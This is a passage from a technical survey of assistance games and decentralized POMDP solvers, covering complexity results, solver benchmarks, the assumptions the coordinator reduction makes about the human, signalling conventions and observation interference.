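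Their proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose $k$ sets from a collection so that they cover as many elements as possible. The elements correspond to reward parameters and the sets to robot actions. The human has $k$ actions, which serve only as signals, and the team receives 1 if the robot picks a set that contains her parameter. Choosing a reply to each signal then means choosing $k$ sets, and the expected reward is the share of elements they cover. A good enough approximation algorithm for assistance games would therefore approximate maximum coverage to within a factor already known to be NP-hard. The hardness result requires the number of human actions to grow, because with a fixed number there are only polynomially many robot policies.

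The 63 per cent is achievable in polynomial time. Adding another reply to the robot's repertoire helps less when the existing replies already suit most parameters, and algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns guarantee this share. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use such an algorithm for repeated play, in which the parameter may change every round and both players learn as they go. Malik and colleagues treat long interactions under one fixed parameter, a case that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave for later work.

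### The cooking experiments of 2018

Malik and colleagues first compared the two updates in exact value iteration. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, including doing nothing:

| Recipes | Coordinator actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| **3** | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| **4** | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| **5** | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
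| **6** | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

The modified update considers only the robot's three actions in every row. Theorem 2 of the paper gives a saving per step of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$, or 9 for two recipes and 27 for three. The ratios measured on a machine with 16 GB of memory are larger, about 63 and 3,550, probably because the savings compound as each step builds its plans out of those from the step after it. More ingredients made the problem harder for both methods, as the number of plans suggests. With three ingredients, the standard update failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

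Two approximate solvers were adapted for larger games. One, point-based value iteration, updates values only at a sample of beliefs. With five ingredients and an hour to run, the standard version found a plan worth 0, while the adapted version reached the maximum of 0.9025. The adapted version also reached this maximum with six and seven ingredients.

The other, a tree search called POMCP, estimates values by simulating many continuations. Its standard version branches on every coordinator action, which means 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 branches for four recipes and four ingredients. The adapted version branches on the robot's five actions. In each simulation, it draws a recipe at random and picks the human's action using separate running estimates for each recipe. After 30,000 simulations in this game, it reached an average value of 0.631 ± 0.221, compared with 0.429 ± 0.183 for the standard version.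 FV-POMCP, a tree search designed for teams that see each other's actions, reached 0.511 ± 0.124. These ranges overlap considerably. The clearer evidence is that only the adapted search could solve games with six and seven ingredients in that number of simulations.

A second test, with a Mars rover collecting rock samples on a five-by-five grid, gave a similar result. The rover takes turns choosing its route with a scientist who knows what each type of rock is worth. Once the rover could move more than one square per turn, both of the other tree searches ran out of memory. The adapted search found the optimal policy for turns of two squares within two hours.

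### When waiting means "sandwich"

In the solution that Malik and colleagues describe for the sandwich and soup, the robot starts by preparing meat while the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. The robot then knows which recipe she wants. Malik and colleagues call her waiting pure signalling, because she would not waste a step if she were cooking alone, and preparing an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot.

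In the comparison, a literal human plays with a robot that learns from watching her. She picks at random among the ingredients that suit her recipe. Bread suits both recipes, so the robot may still be unsure which one she has after her first action. In games with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, these pairs failed to make the right meal up to half the time, while the optimal pairs always succeeded.

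Waiting is only one of several optimal choices for the human in the two-recipe game. Choosing bread would identify the sandwich just as well if she always chose tomatoes for soup. The robot doesn't even need a signal, because both recipes contain meat and at least one unit of bread. It can prepare meat and then bread whatever she does, while she supplies two units of tomatoes for soup or one of bread for a sandwich. Either meal is then ready in two steps, the minimum. The literal pair's failures in this game therefore reflect poor coordination as well as missing information. A signal is necessary when the recipes require different actions from the robot, as the sandwich and the stew do.

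### A human whose choices are noisy

The maximum in the update assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Malik and colleagues also give a version that replaces it with an average over her possible actions:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=\sum_{a^H}\pi^H\big(a^H\mid Q_\sigma(s,\theta,\cdot)\big)\,Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H)$$

Here $\pi^H$ gives the probability of each action as a function of her action values. These values now account for her later mistakes as well as the robot's replies. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H))$. When $\kappa$ is 0 she picks at random, and as it grows her choices approach those of a perfectly rational human. The coordinator can still treat each parameter separately, so the amount of computation is about the same.

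*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) had already derived an update for this kind of human model. Malik and colleagues point out that the earlier method handled only Boltzmann choices and used a grid of beliefs, with no guarantee of optimality. Their version accepts any rule that turns action values into probabilities, including one where the human takes the best action but occasionally chooses at random.

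Theorem 1 does not cover the noisy human because its proof depends on the maximum, and the paper has no separate optimality theorem for the averaged version. Part of the guarantee is easy to recover if the coordinator keeps every plan. Each alpha-vector is then the exact expected total for that plan and the assumed human, so choosing the largest value finds the best deterministic robot plan for her. That plan may not be the best one for a real human whose mistakes differ from the model.

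The published algorithm also prunes plans, however, and with a noisy human pruning can remove the plan that the robot needs. Suppose one action leads to a state where the team can still earn 10, and another, a slip, leads to one where it can earn at most 8. Let $\kappa=1$. If the robot does its best after a slip, the human slips with probability

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{10}+e^{8}}\approx0.119,$$

and the expected total is about 9.76. If the robot instead plans to waste everything after a slip, so that the team gets 0, she almost never slips and the expected total is 9.9995. The wasteful continuation is never better than the helpful one in any state, so ordinary pruning would delete it, yet the best overall plan uses it as a deterrent. A rational human creates no such problem. Improving a reply cannot lower the maximum of her action values, but it can lower their average by drawing her towards a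 worse action.

Games with no last step raise another difficulty because the solver has to repeat the update until the values settle. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example from ordinary reinforcement learning in which repeated averaging with Boltzmann weights has two possible end points, and some updates move the estimates away from both. Games with a fixed number of steps avoid this problem because the solver computes each step's values only once.

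### Solvers since 2025

Newer methods for larger games mostly avoid this search. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) judge that planning over beliefs is still too slow to run while a robot is working with someone, even after the exponential saving. They identify a class of games they call action-separable, where a much shorter calculation gives an exact solution. In their games, the human moves first at each step, and the robot sees her action before responding.

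The method starts with a literal human and a robot that learns from her. It finds the human's best response to that robot, then the robot's best response to that human, and stops. In its block-building example, two blocks are already stacked. One target shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A literal human who wants the second shape might add either block first. If the human wants the first shape but the robot gives it a probability of 0.2, adding a side block raises that probability only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, so the robot adds a block on top and completes the wrong shape. She cannot prevent this when the robot's prior for the first shape is below 1/3.

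A human who anticipates the robot's replies adds a side block only for the first shape and a top block only for the second, and a robot that expects this builds the right shape. To get this result, Lazarski and Fisac let the simulated learner make occasional mistakes. Without these mistakes, both of her actions would be equally good for either shape, and she would have no reason to use a different action for each.

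The solution is optimal if every parameter has its own distinguishing actions and using them loses no reward, because the pair then gets as much reward as it would if the robot knew the parameter. The algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to $|\Theta|\,|A^H|\,|A^R|$ and reports failure if either does not hold. The office-supplies game does not meet these conditions, because the human sometimes gives up a little reward to inform the robot.

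Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give up the joint search to handle far more parameters. Their assistant helps build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many to store even one alpha-vector. They fix a model of the human beforehand, which turns the assistant's task into a single-agent POMDP, and train a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next action. A tree search uses these predictions to choose what to build. With a simulated human trained to imitate real players, the assistant built about 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. PPO, a standard learning method without such a search, built at most 7 per cent even after adjustments.

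This approach looks for the assistant's best response to one human model, so the assistant can benefit from teaching only if the modeled human already teaches. For simplicity, Laidlaw and colleagues define the human's policy as a function of the world state and $\theta$ alone, and cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal policy has this form. But in Corollary 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 paper, the policy also depends on the robot's belief. A human who has already shown that she wants soup may need to act differently from one who hasn't, even with the same ingredients on the table.

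## Computational experiments on general decentralized problems

In a general Dec-POMDP, unlike in an assistance game, every agent keeps collecting private observations, so the number of possible decision rules grows with each step. In the decentralized tiger problem with ten steps, each agent has $3^{1023}$ policies, too many to try. Solvers that treat the team as a single planner have nevertheless produced values for this problem at ten, forty and a hundred steps.

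### Discarding plans with an optimistic estimate

Multi-agent A* builds a joint policy one step at a time. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Zhang, Miehling and Başar, 2019) describes it as a search over a tree in which each node is a sequence of joint rules chosen so far and each branch adds the joint rule for the next step. Each node's estimate is the expected reward of the steps already planned plus an upper bound on what the remaining steps could add. The search always extends the node with the highest estimate. Once it has a complete plan, it can drop every node whose estimate is lower than that plan's value.

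The upper bound comes from an easier version of the problem in which the agents have more information. Extra information cannot hurt them, since they could ignore it. In the three-step tiger problem, the optimum of 5.19 is bounded above by the values found earlier for agents that share what they hear one step late (8.82) or immediately (13.02), and by the value if they could see the tiger (60). Tighter bounds rule out more plans but take longer to compute.

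Suppose the search has found the plan worth 5.19 and now considers opening a door at the first step. Doing so earns at best −15 in expectation, and the tiger then moves to a random door. With two steps left, even agents who share their sounds immediately can expect only 10.82 (by listening once, then opening the door to the treasure if both sounds agree). Such a plan is therefore worth at most about −4.2, which is less than 5.19. Eight of the nine pairs of first actions open a door, so the search can discard 4.25 million of the 4.8 million joint policies without evaluating them.

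Because the estimate is never too low, the search cannot discard the best plan. The search can still run out of time or memory, since each node has as many branches as there are joint rules. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) mentions a later version, policy-finding multi-agent A*, that groups histories together and keeps only a window of recent steps, and notes that this window has to be small.

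### Heuristic search over occupancy states

Multi-agent A* estimates the value of each partial plan separately. The solver of Dibangoye and colleagues, feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI), uses the convexity of the value function to maintain lower and upper bounds on the value of occupancy states, so work on one plan also improves the estimates for others.

FB-HSVI adapts heuristic search value iteration, a single-agent method that Tang, Nayyar and Jain (2023) explain in detail in *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach*. In the single-agent method, each trial starts from the initial belief and takes the action with the highest upper bound. If that action ranked highest only because its bound was loose, updating lowers the bound and a later trial will try another action. The search then follows the observation that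 contributes most to the gap between the upper and lower bounds. When the gap is small enough, it returns to the initial belief, updating both bounds along the way. FB-HSVI searches over occupancy states, where the planner sees no observations, so each trial is a sequence of joint rules. The search can stop when the two bounds at the start differ by less than a chosen $\varepsilon$, which guarantees a plan within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

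Each step of a trial requires finding the best joint rule at the current occupancy state. After two rounds of listening in the tiger problem, there are 6,561 joint rules. The solver can avoid listing them by treating the choice as a constrained optimization problem. The problem has one yes-or-no variable for each agent, private history and action, here 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 variables, with exactly one "yes" for each agent's history. An optimization program fixes some of the variables, computes a bound on what the others could add, and drops all rules that share those fixed values if the bound is too low. Merging equivalent histories reduces the 24 variables to 18.

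Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, timed this technique against plain listing inside the same algorithm. In a standard problem with two recycling robots, listing took 0.04 seconds per update and the optimization took 0.78. With three robots, listing took 143.59 seconds and the optimization took 19.28. With four, listing did not finish within 30 minutes, while the optimization took 836 seconds per update. Because of its overhead, the optimization is faster only when there are many rules, and it postpones the exponential growth by about one robot.

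### One agent's rule at a time

The sequential planner of Peralez and colleagues avoids that optimization by choosing the agents' rules in turn, which, as they proved, costs nothing in optimality. To measure the gain they ran one learning algorithm, oSARSA, in two versions. Both build a plan step by step, usually taking the rule that looks best and sometimes another, and keep a single value list for each step. To escape from poor plans, they occasionally accept a change that lowers the value, and do so less often as time passes. One version chooses a complete joint rule by constrained optimization. The other chooses a rule for one agent, then for the next. Each run had an hour on one processor core, and the values are the best of three runs:

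| Problem | Horizon | FB-HSVI | oSARSA, joint rule | oSARSA, one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger** | 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 15.18 |
| **Tiger** | 20 | 28.75 | 30.37 | 30.37 |
| **Tiger** | 100 | 170.90 | 169.30 | 170.91 |
| **Box pushing** | 10 | 223.74 | 219.19 | 224.26 |
| **Box pushing** | 40 | 636.28 | 918.62 | 941.07 |
| **Box pushing** | 100 | Not available | 1,895.16 | 2,366.21 |
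| **Mars rovers** | 100 | 249.92 | Out of time | 255.18 |

The methods mostly give similar results on short horizons. The sequential version does better in the longer box-pushing runs and can also handle larger teams. In its largest test, with seven recycling robots and ten steps, it reached 185.50. The joint version ran out of time with seven robots even for two steps.

Some of these problems are weak tests of coordination. Peralez and colleagues also ran independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns for itself and treats the others as part of the environment. It scored 308.72 in the 100-step problem with two recycling robots, against 308.79 for the sequential planner, and 94.32 against 94.35 in one of the grid problems. But in the tiger problem it scored −165.42, against 170.91 for the planner.

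oSARSA is guaranteed to approach the optimum if it runs forever, but it has no upper bound, so when the hour is up nobody knows how far away it is. A little arithmetic shows that it can be some way off. With five agents in the tiger problem, the sequential version reports −0.16 for six steps and −5.43 for eight. A team could follow the six-step plan and then listen twice, at a cost of 4, and get −4.16. The best eight-step plan is therefore better than the reported one by at least 1.27.

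The FB-HSVI column fails a similar check. Two agents can play the ten-step plan, forget everything they have heard, and play it again (swapping left and right if the first run has made one door more likely to hide the tiger). This earns at least 30.36 over twenty steps, but the table lists 28.75. Presumably the search stopped before its bounds had met. A solver with an optimality guarantee is only guaranteed to return an optimal plan if it finishes, and a table of best values does not show whether it did.

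### When each agent knows what the one below knows

Sharing information along a chain of command makes the problem much easier. In the hierarchical teams that Peralez and colleagues study, each agent sees the actions and observations of every agent below it, so the bottom agent has no private information and the top agent knows everything the others know. Their example is a line of self-driving vehicles in which each passes its data to the one behind. An assistance game has the same structure, with the robot at the bottom and the human at the top.

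The two-step tiger problem shows how common information reduces the search. Both agents listen, and the second agent also hears what the first one heard. The first agent has 9 rules and the second has 81, because it must respond to four combinations of sounds, so there are 729 joint rules. But the first agent's sound is common information, so the planner can handle each of its two values separately. For each of the first agent's three actions, the planner finds the second agent's best action after each of the second agent's own two sounds. This takes 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 evaluations.

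Under the best rule, the first agent opens the door opposite the sound she heard, and the second agent opens the same door regardless of what he heard. This earns an expected 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5, or 7.5 after subtracting 2 for listening. Without the sharing, the best two-step plan is worth −4.

With more agents, the planner still works from the top of the chain to the bottom. Peralez and colleagues prove that, once the continuation is fixed, the work in one update is proportional to the number of agents, their actions and the situations they can be in, although the number of situations still grows exponentially with the size of the team and the horizon. They also merge histories more aggressively than FB-HSVI. Since the top agent knows everybody's history, two of its histories are equivalent for planning if they lead to the same belief about the world and the same actions by the agents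 below it. The merging can continue down the chain.

They put this update into point-based value iteration, which improves the value only at a sample of occupancy states, and compared it with the version that uses constrained optimization. These are the times for one update and the best values for 30 steps:

| Problem | Agents | Hierarchical update | Value | Constrained optimization | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
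| **Tiger** | 2 | 0.18 s | 112.50 | 1.63 s | 91.81 |
| **Tiger** | 6 | 913 s | 483.78 | Out of time | |
| **Meeting on a grid** | 2 | 0.61 s | 24.44 | 1,329 s | 24.33 |
| **Recycling robots** | 8 | 138 s | 600.00 | Out of time | |
| **Broadcast channel** | 10 | 140 s | 27.75 | Out of time | |

The largest team in any of these experiments has ten agents. The solver is fast, but the first row is less impressive than it looks. Its value of 112.50 is exactly fifteen times 7.5, so the agents can get it by repeating the two-step plan above, in which the second agent never uses what it hears. The solver searched a space of 30-step plans and found no better plan than this repetition.

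The method comes with a bound on its error, which depends on how densely the sample covers the occupancy states that the team could reach. If rewards are not discounted, the bound works out as

$$c\,\delta\,h(h+1),$$

where $c$ is the largest possible reward or penalty, $h$ the horizon, and $\delta$ the greatest distance from a reachable occupancy state to the nearest sampled one. For two agents in the tiger problem, $c$ is 101. With 30 steps and a fairly dense sample, say $\delta=0.01$, the error could be as large as 939, more than eight times the value in the table. The bound proves that denser samples lead to the optimum. It cannot certify a particular answer at this horizon.

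### The coordinator's problem without a last step

If some information becomes common during play, a solver can work directly on the coordinator's POMDP. Tang and colleagues did this for infinite-horizon discounted problems. Their main test is the tiger problem with sounds and actions shared one step late. Each agent's private information is then its latest action and sound, which gives seven cases including the start. A prescription assigns an action to each case, so with three actions the two agents have $3^{14}$, or about 4.8 million, pairs of prescriptions. With three doors there are $4^{26}$, or about $4.5\times10^{15}$.

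A standard POMDP solver cannot begin to solve problems of this size. When Tang and colleagues tried one on a much smaller case with 4,096 pairs of prescriptions, initialization alone took over an hour.

Two years before the sequential planner's tests were published, their own solver split each step into stages and chose one agent's prescription at each. As with the sequential planner, this means the lower bound takes little computation to update. The upper bound is harder because, during the stages, the hidden state includes the action that the first agent has just taken. Two prescriptions that differ only in the action for a single sound then lead to beliefs that give positive probability to different combinations of state and action. The usual upper bound interpolates between visited beliefs, and neither of these two beliefs can be part of a mixture that makes up the other. Learning that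 one prescription is poor therefore gives no information about its near neighbour, and the search would have to try them all.

Tang and colleagues add constraints that hold for every value list, such as that no entry can be lower than the worst possible total reward. These constraints ensure that similar beliefs always have similar upper bounds. Updating the bound still requires optimizing over a prescription and a value list together, which is NP-hard in general, and they use a commercial optimizer for this step.

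| Problem | Discount factor | Pairs of prescriptions | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger, two doors** | 0.9 | $4.8\times10^{6}$ | 32.770 | 32.779 | 56 s |
| **Tiger, two doors** | 0.99 | $4.8\times10^{6}$ | 388.404 | 388.413 | 35 min |
| **Tiger, three doors** | 0.9 | $4.5\times10^{15}$ | 6.714 | 6.724 | 17.7 h |
| **Tiger, three doors** | 0.99 | $4.5\times10^{15}$ | 76.255 | 222.253 | 24 h (limit) |
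| **MultiCast, small** | 0.9 | $2.6\times10^{5}$ | −4.855 | −4.845 | 346 s |
| **MultiCast, large** | 0.9 | $1.7\times10^{10}$ | −10.065 | −10.040 | 24 h (limit) |

These bounds are more informative than a list of best values, because the true optimum has to lie between them. In four of the six cases the gap fell below the target of 0.01. In the large MultiCast problem it stopped at 0.025, which is close enough for most purposes. With three doors and a discount factor of 0.99, the optimum could be almost three times the value the plan is known to achieve. Tang and colleagues conjecture that the plan is already close to optimal and only the upper bound is slow to converge. Their other three-door case supports this, since its lower bound had reached 5.99 after three hours and rose by only 0.72 in the next fifteen, so most of the running time went into proving that the plan was good.

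### Planning during play

All these solvers compute a complete plan beforehand. Zhang and colleagues instead let the agents plan as they act. Before each action, an agent simulates many possible futures and builds a search tree whose branches are joint prescriptions and newly shared data. The method needs only a simulator, and it represents the common-information belief with a few hundred sampled states.

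Each agent builds its own copy of the search tree, and the copies are identical because all the agents use the same random numbers, agreed in advance. The search converges to the optimal value as the number of simulations grows. Zhang and colleagues tested it on one problem, in which two agents defend a computer network and learn each other's alerts and actions one step late. Each defender has two actions and four possible states of private information, which gives 256 pairs of prescriptions. The expected cost fell as the agents ran more simulations. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the result with other solvers.

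This search lists the prescriptions, which is infeasible in larger games. In the card game Hanabi, for example, players see one another's cards but not their own. With two players, a player's private information is the other's hand of five cards, which can take up to $25^5$, or nearly ten million, values. A prescription must specify an action for each value. Public-belief methods for Hanabi approximate the coordinator's belief and train a neural network to propose prescriptions, but they no longer guarantee an optimal plan.

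All these experiments assume that one procedure determines the rules for the whole team and that every agent follows them, and the shared random numbers make this explicit. The scores come from a model built on that assumption, and none of the solvers above was tested with a partner it had not programmed. A high score is therefore evidence that the rules work well together, but not evidence about how a team would perform if one member followed a different rule, even one from another optimal plan, as with the two rescuers who each always enter a different door.

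### Giving up the occupancy state

Two papers from 2026 return to improving one agent's policy at a time, on the grounds that joint histories are too numerous to track. In *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics*, You, Schutz and colleagues (2026) study teams whose only uncertainty is the starting state. Once that state is fixed, every action has a single result and every observation is determined. Robots that must find out which paths through a forest are blocked face roughly this situation.

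Their solver, Iterative Deterministic POMDP Planning, starts by having each agent plan as if the others could see the whole state. It then computes one agent's best response at a time until the result stops changing. They prove that finding each best response is a single-agent problem in which only the starting state is random. Such problems are comparatively easy because each observation can only rule out starting states, and fast solvers for them exist.

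You and colleagues argue that occupancy states are impractical here, even without randomness, because an agent may have thousands of possible observations at each step. If two agents have a thousand each, there are a million joint observations at one step and $10^{12}$ joint histories after two. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because under a fixed joint policy each starting state leads to exactly one joint history, so an occupancy state never has more nonzero entries than there are starting states. The number of possible rules is the larger obstacle, though there can also be many starting states. The benchmarks they propose have up to millions of states, far more than any problem in the tables above, but their solver guarantees only that each agent's policy is a best response to the others'.

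Sinha and colleagues limit what each agent can remember. An agent has a fixed number of memory states and, after each observation, chooses an action and its next memory state. The best such policy may be worse than the best policy based on full histories, but it is small enough to run on a simple device. They too improve the agents' policies one at a time, and each round takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. To avoid stopping at a poor policy, they change the objective at the start of the search.

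Their example is a payoff table like the earlier one with two mutual best responses:

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: A** | 2 | −10 |
| **First agent: B** | −10 | 6 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing A with probability 0.9. The first agent expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 from A and −8.4 from B, so she settles on A, her partner follows, and the team is stuck at 2. Now let her maximize a risk-seeking value instead,

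$$\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],$$

where $X$ is the payoff and a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to good outcomes. With $\lambda=1$, option A is worth about 1.9 and B about 3.7. She chooses B, her partner's best response is B, and the team gets 6. The solver gradually reduces $\lambda$ to zero, so that in the end it optimizes the ordinary expected reward.

This works only while each agent still chooses B with some probability. If an agent's partner chose A with certainty, B would be worth −10 to her at any $\lambda$. Ordinary best responses become deterministic after one round, so Sinha and colleagues move each policy only part of the way towards the best response.

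On several standard Dec-POMDPs, they report values comparable to those of the best existing solvers, including FB-HSVI, and further improvement when the agents have more memory. The proof covers convergence to a local optimum, where no agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy. The evidence that this optimum is usually good is experimental and comes from problems small enough for the older solvers to provide a value for comparison. For teams too large for those solvers, the method does not indicate how much reward the agents are missing.

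## What the reduction requires of the human

A programmer who has solved a Dec-POMDP can install the resulting rules in every agent, but in an assistance game one of the agents is a person, who cannot be programmed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their reduction treats both players as programmable, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". The optimal pair of policies is the best that the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding this pair does not solve the game for a robot working with a real person.

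### Four requirements in the proof

In the proof that the coordinator's problem is equivalent to the game, each player works out the coordinator's whole choice $(\gamma^H,a^R)$ from the world state $s$ and the robot's belief $b$. When the human takes an action $a^H$, the robot rules out every $\theta$ for which $\gamma^H$ gives a different action.

For this to work, the human has to meet four requirements:

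- She and the robot must start with the same model and the same prior $P_0$. The coordinator's plan depends on both, and the prior supplies the first belief.
- Each must see the other's actions and know that the other sees them. Otherwise $a^H$ is not common information, and the two may update differently.
- She must be able to compute the robot's belief. The update uses her prescribed action for every value of $\theta$, so a person who wants soup has to know what she would have done if she had wanted a sandwich.
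- She must play the prescription that the robot assumes. The update gives a correct belief only if that rule produced her action.

In a team of machines, these conditions make the method attractive. Nayyar and colleagues explain that an agent relying on its own belief must predict what the others will do, and that its belief may be inconsistent with theirs. Beliefs based on common information are always consistent, and each agent knows the others' rules. Lazarski and Fisac point out that in an assistance game, either player can compute the robot's belief, but only for a particular human policy.

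A robot may not detect that the fourth condition has failed. If the human takes an action that the assumed rule gives to no remaining value of $\theta$, the update rules out every value and the robot has no belief to act on. Any other departure looks like correct play by someone with a different goal, and the robot may become certain of the wrong goal. If the robot's model allows for occasional mistakes, the update never rules out every value, but the robot then needs the right model of her mistakes.

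### Why she needs to know the robot's belief

In an example game with two steps, the human has one of two equally likely goals, A or B. At each step she either works, which gives the team a reward of 1, or signals, which gives no reward. The robot sees her action and then guesses her goal, and each correct guess gives the team a reward of 10. The world state never changes.

The best plan is for the human to signal at the first step if she wants A and to work if she wants B. The robot then knows the goal and guesses correctly twice, for a reward of 20. At the second step she has nothing left to convey, so she works whatever her goal is. Her work adds 1 in total if she wants A and 2 if she wants B, an average of 1.5, so the expected total is 21.5. Revealing the goal at the first step is worthwhile because it lowers the expected reward from work by only 0.5, while hiding it would lower the expected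 reward from the first guess alone by 5.

If she wants A, she signals and then works, although neither the world state nor her goal has changed. Only the robot's belief has. A human who ignores that belief has to behave the same way at both steps. If she signals twice for A and works twice for B, the robot still earns 20, but her own work averages only 1, so the total is 21. If she always works, the robot can only guess at random, and the total is 12. Randomising doesn't help her either. If she signals for A with probability $p$ at each step and always works for B, the expected total is

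$$12+14p-5p^2,$$

which rises all the way to 21 at $p=1$. Signalling for B some of the time as well cannot raise it any further.

The two-step game is a counterexample to the claim, repeated by Laidlaw and colleagues, that some optimal human policy depends only on $s$ and $\theta$. The best policy of that form scores 0.5 less than the optimal policy.

Counting the step number as part of the state does not make the statement true in general either. It works in the original game, where the human can signal at step one and work at step two without tracking the robot's belief. But suppose that half the time she is visibly too busy to signal at the first step, and that she is always free at the second. If she tracks the robot's belief, she signals at the second step only when she could not signal at the first. The pair gets 21.5 when she starts free and 16.5 when she starts busy, an average of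 19. If she knows only her goal, the current state and the step number, she cannot tell the two cases apart at the second step. Her best policy is to signal for A at that step in both cases, which gives an average of 18.75.

This error probably matters little for the AssistanceZero experiments, which use a fixed model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that a human policy could in general depend on the history. But under their definition, a human cannot stop explaining once the assistant has understood unless something in the visible world has changed.

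The two-step game also shows why the players need the same prior. If the goals are not equally likely, the human should signal for the less likely one, because she then gives up work less often. Suppose she thinks A has a probability of 0.49 and the robot thinks it is 0.51. She signals when she wants A and works when she wants B, but the robot takes a signal to mean B and work to mean A. It therefore guesses wrong whichever goal she has, and the team gets 1 or 2 instead of 21 or 22. The robot doesn't discover the mistake because it never observes its rewards.

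### Two conventions for paperclips and staples

When the odds are exactly equal, "signal for A" and "signal for B" are both optimal. A *convention* is a shared understanding of which action stands for which private information when several would work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that several optimal pairs create a coordination problem of the kind Craig Boutilier described in 1999, and they leave it to future work.

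Many conventions can be equally good. Suppose there are four goals and four signals, and the signals have no other effect. Any one-to-one matching of signals to goals works perfectly if both players use it, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such conventions. If each player picks one at random, they agree on the meaning of one signal in four on average, so the robot does no better than if it guessed the goal.

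The problem can remain even when one convention is better than the rest. In the office-supplies game, the natural convention, where two staples mean "I want staples", is worth about 69.27, and the reversed one about 68.28. Two players who both looked for the best convention would choose the natural one. But the reversed one is also stable, so a robot that learned by adapting to a partner could settle on it.

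Suppose such a robot meets a human who uses the natural convention. If $\theta$ is below $c=41/92$, she makes two staples, worth $2(1-\theta)$ to her. The robot replies with 90 paperclips, worth $90\theta$, and the total is $2+88\theta$. High values of $\theta$ give the mirror image. In between, she makes one of each, which has the same meaning in both conventions, and the total is 51. The expected value is

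$$2\int_0^{c}(2+88\theta)\,d\theta+51(1-2c)=51-98c+88c^2\approx24.80.$$

The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| | Robot uses natural convention | Robot uses reversed convention | Robot ignores her and makes 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human uses natural convention** | 69.27 | 24.80 | 51.49 |
| **Human uses reversed convention** | 23.87 | 68.28 | 50.51 |

A robot that misreads her does less than half as well as one that pays no attention. If the robot is unsure of her convention, it should therefore be cautious. Let $q$ be its probability that she uses the natural one. Reading her actions that way is better than making 50 of each when

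$$69.27q+23.87(1-q)>51.49q+50.51(1-q),$$

which holds when $q$ is above about 0.60. By a similar calculation, the robot should use the reversed reading only if $q$ is below about 0.40. Between those values, its best plan is to ignore her.

A wrong assumption about the human's rule lowers the payoff only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose the robot expects her to teach, with thresholds at 41/92 and 51/92, but she is literal and makes one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. The robot's beliefs are then slightly wrong, but its best replies are the same for both kinds of human, so the pair gets 69.00, as much as if the robot had known she was literal.

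### When the robot has private observations

In all these examples the robot sees only what the human sees, so she can work out its belief. Suppose instead that in the two-step game the robot misses her first action with probability 0.2 but always sees her second, and she cannot tell whether it missed the first. If she signals for A once and then works, the expected total is 19.5. If she signals twice, the total is 20. If she could tell whether the robot had missed the first signal, she would repeat it only when necessary, and the expected total would be 20.4. Repeating the signal is worthwhile whenever the robot's chance of missing the first one is above 0.1, so she now has to reason about what the robot might believe.

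*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the general case, in which the human and the assistant each receive their own observations. Such a game can be as hard as any two-player Dec-POMDP, so finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general. The assistant now needs a rule for using its private information, and the human has to know this rule as well as her own, because her observations may depend on the assistant's actions.

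Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the game and the assistant's fixed policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world, meaning that the probabilities she assigns match how often things turn out to be true. If the assistant changes its policy between games, she also needs to know how it does so. She doesn't need to know the policy exactly if she has a calibrated probability distribution over the possible policies.

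The assistant may also control what she sees. Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if she could reproduce the second from the first, perhaps with added noise, without knowing the true state.

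In one example, a human wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors, and asks for a list of available versions. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only hide entries in the list. Suppose the list has five versions, two of them compatible. If she picks from the full list at random, she succeeds with probability 0.4. If the assistant hides the three incompatible versions, she always succeeds. Every optimal pair of policies in this game requires the assistant to interfere with what she sees, even though both want the same thing. She doesn't need to know a prearranged code, because she can pick any version on the shortened list.

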